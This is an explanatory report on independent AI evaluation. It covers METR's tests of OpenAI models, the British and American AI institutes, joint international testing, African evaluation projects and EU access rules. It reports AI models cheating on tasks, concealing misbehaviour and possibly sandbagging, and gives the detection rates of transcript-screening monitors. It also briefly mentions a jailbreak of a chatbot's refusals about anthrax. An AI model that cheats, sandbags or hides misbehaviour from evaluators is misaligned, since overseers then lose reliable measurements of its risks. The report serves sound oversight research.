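Scoring matters so much because Sol was near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. If a model completes 90% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, a curve through those two points gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. Completing 65% of the 16-hour tasks instead would raise the time horizon to about 96 hours, and completing 75% would raise it above 1,500 hours. Once a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, the estimate comes from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks tested, so a few disputed runs can change it greatly.

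Cheating had mattered much less seven months earlier, when METR tested Codex-Max. METR reclassified 14 of the model's 385 runs on the longer tasks as cheating, which lowered its time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The higher figure would not have changed METR's conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, but METR did not trust the 11.3-hour figure, so it is a poor basis for a ranking.

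Without a reliable measurement, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence here because the test should have helped establish whether it had held. In November 2025, METR had projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. Sol arrived two months after that date, and its estimate of 11.3 hours is within the projected limit, while the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far above it.

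METR's conclusion is also narrower than OpenAI's, so it does not confirm OpenAI's whole claim. METR did not believe that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below the lower "High" threshold as well.

METR focused on what Sol could do and did not fully assess how it tends to behave. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI reported. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and disclosed it to METR, and would probably detect more serious problems too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

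METR finds bad behaviour reassuring and good behaviour alarming because, it argues, an outside test cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR thinks only deep access to the developer's internal systems could do so. The reassurance also depends on OpenAI having reported the incidents fully, which METR could not confirm by testing the model.

### What more access would fix

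More access would help most with sandbagging and unverified answers. In the Codex-Max test, METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. OpenAI supplied the reasoning through a connection without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a developer keeps no copy of what the tester sends. An evaluator with private test tasks has good reason to limit its use of a connection that lets the developer keep copies of them. METR said it hoped to analyse the reasoning in all its main tests in future.

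Letting METR train the model, the remedy that worked for Taylor and colleagues, would help more. After the GPT-5 test, METR expected models closer to dangerous abilities to need stronger elicitation through training. Neither OpenAI's summaries of the o3 and GPT-5 tests nor METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol mention permission to train a model. To check OpenAI's written answers, METR would need training records, internal logs and the chance to question staff.

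Even with full access to Sol, METR could not have measured a reliable time horizon, because it also needs longer tasks. In November 2025 it had very few that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Such tasks are expensive to build, and timing just three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work. An evaluator has to build and time the tasks before the model arrives, and by the time they are ready, they may be too easy for the next model.

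Evaluators would also reduce cheating by closing the gaps that let a model see hidden answers and by stating more clearly which strategies they forbid. METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks affect how often models cheat. Access to a model's reasoning makes cheating easier to find, but evaluators still have to decide how to score it.

Software that screens transcripts also needs improvement. In the Codex-Max test, METR's screening tool flagged 27 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14 of them. On examples from earlier work, the tool caught 95% of known cheating but only 79% of artificial sandbagging. If real sandbagging is at least as hard to spot, the tool would miss at least a fifth of it, even with every transcript available.

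### Free access without payment

METR does not accept payment for these assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. These rules are stricter than SecureBio's. According to its website, METR gets most of its income from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

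METR accepts access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text that developers count to charge for use of their models. METR uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt all of this work. The amounts can be large. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, the 385 runs it screened for cheating would have used about 12 billion tokens, though many may have used far fewer.

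Donors' money could replace some of this, because anyone can pay to use a released model. But only OpenAI can give METR access to an unreleased model, its raw reasoning or OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. So even when METR refuses payment, it still depends on OpenAI to invite it back.

METR responds to concerns about its independence mostly through disclosure. It lists the companies that supply access and tokens, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It also argues that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. This response addresses concerns about money better than concerns about access, which METR has largely conceded. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early tests as informal pilots and said that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments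 on access, which METR did not yet have.

Some evidence suggests that METR's dependence on developers has not made it timid. It reported Sol's record rate of cheating on launch day and told readers that its own headline figures were unreliable. It has also published tests of Chinese models by DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, so it would still have models to test if an American developer stopped inviting it. But a dependent evaluator might also avoid a question or choose a gentler test, and outsiders would not notice, because they see only the findings METR publishes.

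### OpenAI's right of approval

METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol begin with the same notice, which says that METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve each report. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It could freely publish whatever depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

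OpenAI has a legitimate interest in checking for trade secrets, and an evaluator that leaked them would soon lose its access. METR therefore limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Thieves also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

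However, a developer can review a report for secrets without having a veto over its conclusions, and SecureBio allows only the review. Under OpenAI's terms, greater access can reduce an evaluator's freedom to publish, because the more its conclusions depend on raw reasoning and private answers, the more of its report OpenAI can legally block. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight", but defends them as a way to develop good methods before a formal oversight relationship adds friction.

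### The tests compared with AEF-1

| | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 15 days | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | Not stated in METR's report |
| Model's reasoning | Not among the items OpenAI listed | Some assessments | 81 transcripts examined | Raw reasoning available |
| Background from OpenAI | Some internal test results | All key information METR requested | Written answers, not verified | Benchmark scores, incidents and updated written answers |
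| OpenAI's approval of the report | Not stated in the system card | Not stated in the system card | Required | Required |
| Time horizon | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 42 min | No robust figure |

All four tests met AEF-1's low minimum for access, since METR could send the models whatever inputs it chose. None of the three with a known length reached the 20 business days that the standard says evaluators often need (three weeks is 15 business days, and two weeks is ten). METR did not report running out of computing power in the Codex-Max test, and tokens beyond about 5 million per attempt brought only modest gains.

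By its own account, METR had good analytic autonomy in the Codex-Max and Sol tests, but its legal position was poor. It chose its own methods and says its conclusions were its own, but AEF-1 also calls for freedom to state those conclusions, and OpenAI could have prevented METR from doing so. METR is strongest on transparency, as it publishes its uncertainty, its doubts about its own tasks and the assurances it took on trust. However, the Sol report doesn't say how long METR had access to the model, which the Codex-Max report set out day by day.

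METR's access clearly improved between o3 and Sol. OpenAI shared a subset of its test results for o3, and for Sol it shared raw reasoning, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and reports of internal incidents. METR's legal right to publish did not improve between November 2025 and June 2026. Its main measurement also became less informative because the models had become too capable for the tasks.

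More testing time before release would also do little about dangers that arise earlier. After testing GPT-5, METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it received access, because OpenAI could already use the model internally and thieves could already steal it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made the general argument in January 2025 and called on developers to disclose how they decide to build larger models and how they manage the risks of using them internally. METR's *November 2025 progress report* announced a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time. METR has since investigated OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face and tested, from inside OpenAI, how the company monitors its own agents.

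## Government institutes in Britain, the United States and their international network

A government can fund its evaluators from taxes, so they don't need donors as METR does, but they still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test such models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to provide one. The two institutes differ much more in their funding, staff and publications.

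### Legal basis and changes of name

UK AISI and CAISI both started in November 2023 as AI safety institutes. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties or powers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and originated in an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI in his first week back in office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute survived because the new administration chose to keep it.

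Congress may write the centre into law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would do so and authorise the centre's funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies would not have to give it access to their models unless the statute required it.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain did so in February, when ministers said the institute would concentrate on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American change, in June, went further because it altered the institute's purpose as well as its subject. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the centre would "evaluate and enhance US innovation". Its tasks include helping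 companies develop voluntary standards, testing for national security risks and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. A body that both promotes an industry and tests its products has a conflict of interest. UK AISI has a milder version of this conflict, because its parent department also tries to attract AI investment.

In autumn 2026 the American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order in late September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that, for now, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one.

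Voluntary agreements have given both institutes real access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results. Governments also have informal influence, as OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. But this influence lasts only as long as the government wants to use it, and no court can enforce it.

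### Budgets, publications and political control

| | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Own statute | No | No, but a House committee has advanced a bill |
| Power to compel access | None | None |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with recent departures |
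| Head | Interim director | Acting director since July 2026 |
| Publication | Continues | Stopped by August 2026 |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Since CAISI has $10 million, that implies about $80 million for UK AISI, which roughly agrees with the £66 million a year that the institute quoted when recruiting in 2025. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, pension and overheads, CAISI's budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, along with teams for policy, operations and strategy. In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks.

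The British institute publishes reports on trends in AI and on individual models, but the reports are sometimes incomplete. In May 2024 it reported results for five models under colour names, so readers could not tell which company had made which model. Like METR, an institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid annoying developers.

CAISI also used to publish its evaluations. In September 2025 it released a critical evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports, and Congress had begun to ask why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Unpublished tests can still help officials and developers, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a centre tests carefully or hardly at all.

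The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

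Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

UK AISI is close to its head of government as well. It advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This helps findings reach people who can act on them, but it is dangerous if those people can also stop publication. CAISI no longer publishes its reports, so nobody outside government can check whether its findings have changed.

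Some American bills would have CAISI license private evaluators, which makes its weakness more serious. CAISI is exposed to political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect a licensing body from all three.

### The skills a team needs

In May 2026, four experts at UK AISI's offices tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused their direct requests, they used a custom algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. A test like this needs a programmer who can attack the model's safeguards, a biologist who can tell whether the instructions would work, and someone who knows enough statistics to decide how many attempts to make.

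Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which technical skill ranked first among the conditions for credible verification. They think a team also needs people who can interview staff, analyse risks and understand the setting in which an AI system will be used. A team needs interviewers if it checks whether a company follows its own safety rules, but not if it only tests models.

No established qualification shows that someone has these skills. In *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen examined what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession. Kalkar and colleagues draw on this work when they call for codes of conduct like those in medicine and law. They also propose exams modelled on those for forensic laboratories, where an examiner can slip simulated cases into analysts' ordinary work without their knowledge. An exam for AI evaluators could look like the contest by Taylor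 and colleagues, in which two of the five models were sandbagging. The investigators in that contest would have failed such an exam, which is a reason to test methods as well as people.

Small teams also have to choose what to leave out. France's evaluation institute advises them to start with the decision their work will inform and ask what result would change it. It also advises them to run light tests first and go deeper only if these show a signal, according to a summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This saves staff time, but a light test involves little elicitation, so it may show no signal even when a model is capable of causing harm.

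### What public pay can attract

In 2025, UK AISI advertised most technical jobs at salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. The general pay scale for American federal employees was capped at $195,200 that year. Frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares.

Governments can still recruit good people because they offer work that a developer can't. Staff at UK AISI can examine unreleased models from several competing companies and advise ministers on what to do about them. UK AISI's leaders include people who have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Pay probably matters more to mid-career people, who have fewer savings and may be choosing between a government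 salary and shares in a fast-growing company.

Private evaluators have been growing quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and roughly $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, about seven times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. This comparison somewhat overstates METR's relative funding, because donors may pay out the commitments over several years. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law and finance, has grown from 8 to about 30 staff, still less than a third of the size of UK AISI's technical staff.

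More money does not immediately produce more evaluators. METR, Vals AI, the government institutes and the developers recruit from much the same group of people, so when one of them hires someone, another may lose an employee. A more optimistic article in Fortune (2026) accepts that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the developers, but argues that technical talent is not what is missing, citing organisations such as METR. It argues that a law requiring independent verification would attract engineers, security researchers and auditors to the field. This is plausible over several years, but it offers little help to an institute that has to test a new model next month, or to a legislature that wants dozens of audits as soon as its law takes effect.

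### Movement between developers and evaluators

People move between the American institute and outside AI organizations in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center before he became head of AI safety at the institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director, went to Transluce and led the work on AEF-1.

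Former developer staff know how companies train models and where problems are likely to be hidden, but they may also own shares in their old employer or hope to return. Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, evaluators should not take part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. A hope of returning is harder to regulate. Waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose would help, but a small institute that could not hire anyone from a developer for a year or two would have trouble filling its most technical posts.

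UK AISI also has a financial connection to developers. OpenAI and Microsoft support its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. The money goes to research rather than to tests of OpenAI's models, so it is less troubling than a fee for an evaluation. Still, the institute could lose OpenAI's support if relations between them get worse.

Evaluators who have no financial ties to developers may still think like them. In September 2026, Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, described "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. They warn that the field could become a "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues, who quote the description of entanglement, report that the two groups often share professional and social networks and have similar ideas about the nature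 of AI risks.

A shared outlook can distort evaluation even when evaluators report their results honestly. If nearly all of them worry most about biological weapons and loss of control, they will build tests for those dangers and publish careful findings, but nobody will measure how often a model gives bad advice about a benefits claim. Adding another evaluator with the same background would not help much.

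This criticism has reasonable replies. People who have worked on similar problems tend to know each other, and some of their agreement may come from evidence. METR's report on Sol shows that evaluators who share a developer's concerns can still publish unwelcome findings. UK AISI presents its staff's experience at AI companies as a strength, but also employs people from intelligence and national security, whose backgrounds differ from those of most AI researchers. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators have values, and want them to state their value judgements openly and keep a record connecting each finding to its evidence, so that someone with different views can challenge it.

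These replies answer the charge of leniency better than the charge of narrowness. A record of the evidence lets critics check the tests that evaluators ran, but does not show what other evaluators would have tested. Critics have interests too. The paper by Kalkar and colleagues calls for more testing of AI in everyday use, and two of its authors run a project that does this. They may still be right, and the obvious way to find out is to fund evaluators with different priorities and compare their findings.

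### Scale AI as an outside evaluator

A government institute short of staff can pass some of its work to a company. In February 2025 the American institute, still under its original name, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf. Scale's research laboratory and the institute would write tests together. Developers of any size could volunteer their models for testing and decide whether to share the results with the government.

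Scale was already an awkward choice because its main business was preparing training data for AI developers. It might have to criticise the models of its own customers, who included OpenAI, Google and Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, reportedly without voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

After that, Scale was not a credible independent evaluator of Meta's models. It was also poorly placed to test competitors' models, because they would have had to show unreleased models to a company that Meta half owned. OpenAI began to wind down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same. Meta's lack of voting rights limited its formal control, but Scale's owners still had a large financial interest in how Meta's models compared with others.

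The AI Evaluator Forum's later conditions for evaluators inside companies would rule out such a stake, while AEF-1 calls mainly for disclosure. Under either, a check on the day of appointment would have missed Meta's stake, which it bought four months later. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body periodically review each evaluator's conflicts of interest and withdraw the evaluator's status if necessary. If reviews were yearly, a deal like Meta's could go unexamined for months. An evaluator should probably have to report a change of ownership before it happens, and the authority needs someone else who can take over the tests.

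### Three joint testing exercises

Institutes can also share work with each other. Their international network had released the results of three joint testing exercises by October 2026, and it now also publishes guidance on best practice. Adan and colleagues examined who did what in each exercise.

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the network's first joint test, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

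The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safety in ten languages. For the language tests, Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. In Swahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

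The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

Automated scoring was a problem in both later exercises. In the second, people and the AI scorer disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the third, people disagreed with the least reliable AI scorer 41% of the time and with the most reliable one 15% of the time. For most types of risk, disagreement was most common in Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

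Errors of this size can overwhelm a result. Suppose an agent actually fails in 10% of cases, and the scorer misjudges 15% of the failures and 15% of the successes. Out of every 100 cases, it will correctly count 8.5 as failures and wrongly count another 13.5, giving a measured failure rate of 22%. With an error rate of 41%, the measured rate would be about 43%. Someone comparing the English and Kiswahili results might conclude that the agent was much more dangerous in Kiswahili, when most of the difference came from the scorer. Native speakers are the most likely to notice this, so it matters whether they can change how the scoring works.

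### PAAI and the roles of ten institutes

Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI to analyse such arrangements. The letters stand for power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power has two parts, design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what evaluators test and how they score it. It includes the power to set the rules and the lesser power to contribute tasks or translations under others' rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs.

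Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, such as how long they can keep them and whether they run the models themselves. Adequacy means the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence means evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's approval.

The framework sorts evaluators by who controls the design of a test and who controls the infrastructure to run it. In "extractive collaboration", local participants supply data or labour but control neither. In "dependent innovation", they design the test but need someone else's resources to run it. Evaluators with at least some control of both have "constrained independence", usually limited by money. An institute may also run tests that others designed, which Adan and colleagues call "execution without design".

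The table records the role of every member institute in each exercise, with 29 records in all. The report on the pilot lists only the pilot's three leaders, so the table shows no role in it for other members.

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
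| Britain | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on the analysis | Absent |
| Japan | No record | Led part and ran models | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | No record | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | No record | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
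| South Korea | No record | Translated and analysed | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | No record | Commented on the analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No record | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| Kenya | No record | Labelled and analysed | Designed new tasks |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. The leaders built the analysis tools too, so the same few institutes set the rules and carried out the tests.

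Kenya's part in the design grew. In the second exercise, its staff labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they created ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France's was the only other non-leading institute to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules, and the reports do not record Kenya running a model in either exercise.

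Kenya's tasks covered risks that the other institutes had not included, which is some evidence for Bogen's worry about shared outlooks. The tasks also show that wider participation can help even when the newcomers don't control the infrastructure. Kenya apparently lacks the means to run the tasks again on next year's models if the network loses interest. Its institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power.

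Poverty cannot fully explain why some countries have no recorded model runs, because Canada is rich and has none either. Canada handled translation, labelling and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, and may have preferred this work. Dividing the tasks is also efficient, since ten institutes do not all need to build the same testing platform. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would cost more, but it would let the other participants check the leaders' results.

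An institute can lead an exercise and still lack full control over its other work. The pilot and the language tests used models that anyone can download. When UK AISI tests an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it can design the test, but the company controls access. In PAAI's terms, this looks like dependent innovation, and METR is in the same position. Adan and colleagues plan to apply the framework to evaluators in high-income countries but have not yet done so.

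### Twelve African projects

The same researchers also applied PAAI to twelve Africa-related evaluation projects dating from November 2022 to December 2025. They started with more than 200 sources and examined 47 closely. Ten of the twelve projects tested models or benchmarks, and the other two reviewed existing tests or studies.

Projects that controlled only their design were at most partly independent. For example, an African research community designed Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages. The team ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, and the companies could have ended that access at any time. OpenAI also provided free credits, and several of Uhura's authors worked there. Only two projects, the Ugandan and South African ones that came closest to meeting AEF-1, controlled both design and infrastructure, and only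 they were highly independent.

Independence was not always expensive. The Ugandan study used about 20 hours on high-end graphics chips, paid for by a grant. A shortage of computers was not always the obstacle, either. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona ran on one ordinary graphics card. Ten of the paper's authors are from African institutions and are credited with collecting images, but the paper describes no African role in the design or analysis. For a larger role, they would have needed expertise and a say in the research more than hardware.

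All twelve projects relied on temporary resources. One team combined five sources of money and computing, each with its own application. Teams like this can produce a good study but may have no way to repeat it when a developer releases a new model. None of the projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late to affect the decision to release it.

The finding about control is partly true by definition, because independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, which evaluators usually can't do without infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the result as a pattern documented in a few cases. The classification also depends on how they treat money. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count a company's computing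 credits as only partly so. This is sensible for a single study, but over a longer period an evaluator may depend on its donor's next decision as much as on a company's.

The study relies on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other participants. Kenya may have run a model even if the reports do not mention it, or it may have agreed to specialise in other work. Most of the contracts that govern access are private. The joint exercises are not a fully independent check on the African findings, because the twelve projects include Kenya's part in two of those exercises. Three researchers classified every project independently and then settled their differences by discussion, but they did not publish how often they had disagreed. They plan to interview participants, who could explain whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

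## The European Union's legal right of access to models

METR, UK AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to give it access to a model already on the European market, and can fine the company if it refuses. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

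EU law also encourages developers to arrange outside testing themselves. Those that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have committed to using independent external evaluators. The European Commission sets separate requirements for these evaluators and for the experts it may appoint itself, according to its *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

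### When the Commission may test a model

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for such models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces the provision that lets the Office evaluate them after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models that could significantly affect people across the EU. The main trigger for such an investigation is an alert from the Commission's scientific panel, but the Office can also start one without an alert.

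The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards before it asks for access. The request must include its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. These can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

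The Commission's right of access has gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission therefore has a much weaker claim to access models just before release, when METR runs its most useful tests, than after it.

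The Commission can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it, including members of the scientific panel. It appointed the panel in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, most members work at universities, and their expertise includes capability evaluation, cyber-attacks and the security of developers' own systems.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

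Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The category covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply. PPC Land reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft committed to it and that Meta declined.

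Signatories to the Code undertake to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They need no outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable.

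The exception for failed searches is understandable because there are so few evaluation organisations. But a developer that offers very little time or poor access may find that no suitable evaluator wants the work, and could then rely on the exception.

Under the Code, evaluators are qualified if they know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. Signatories must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, and must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This last rule would have helped METR in the Codex-Max test, when OpenAI could keep copies of METR's tasks.

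The Code's language on access is vague. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about which of these applies to a particular model.

The AI Office has started to define which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to evaluation experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports positive feedback, concerns, and requests to clarify how the Office would score financial and managerial independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Official scores would provide some of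 the outside checking that AEF-1 lacks, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

### How the rules on access changed before adoption

The Act mentions only access through APIs (the connections through which software uses a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules with a much longer list, which included model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission adopted the rules on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

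The whole list was kept. With the weights, the Commission could train a model not to sandbag. By modifying the system's state, it could probably repeat Anthropic's experiment in suppressing a model's talk of being tested. The developer must also ensure that technical limits do not materially impede the work, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds. An evaluator limited to five runs at once, as in the earlier example of the ten-day test, could use such a rule to demand more.

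| | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of the developer's staff | Listed | Listed, and explicitly not the limit |
| Developer's logs of the Commission's testing | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
| Experts' contracts with developers | Commission considers the past 12 months | Commission considers at least the past 12 months |
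| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Loss of independence during the work | No express power to dismiss the expert | Commission may end the appointment |
| Developer's time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to staff-level access because the standard would differ between developers. PPC Land reports that the association wanted the rules to allow only necessary and proportionate access. The association has a point about the differing standard, because a company that gives few employees access to its weights could have argued that the Commission was entitled to little. The adopted wording prevents this by making clear that the Commission can ask for more access than employees have. It also requires the access to suit the aims of the evaluation, which partly meets the association's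 concern. The association also complained that developers could not contest the terms before they had to comply. The adopted rules still contain no special procedure for contesting them, though a developer can ask for more time.

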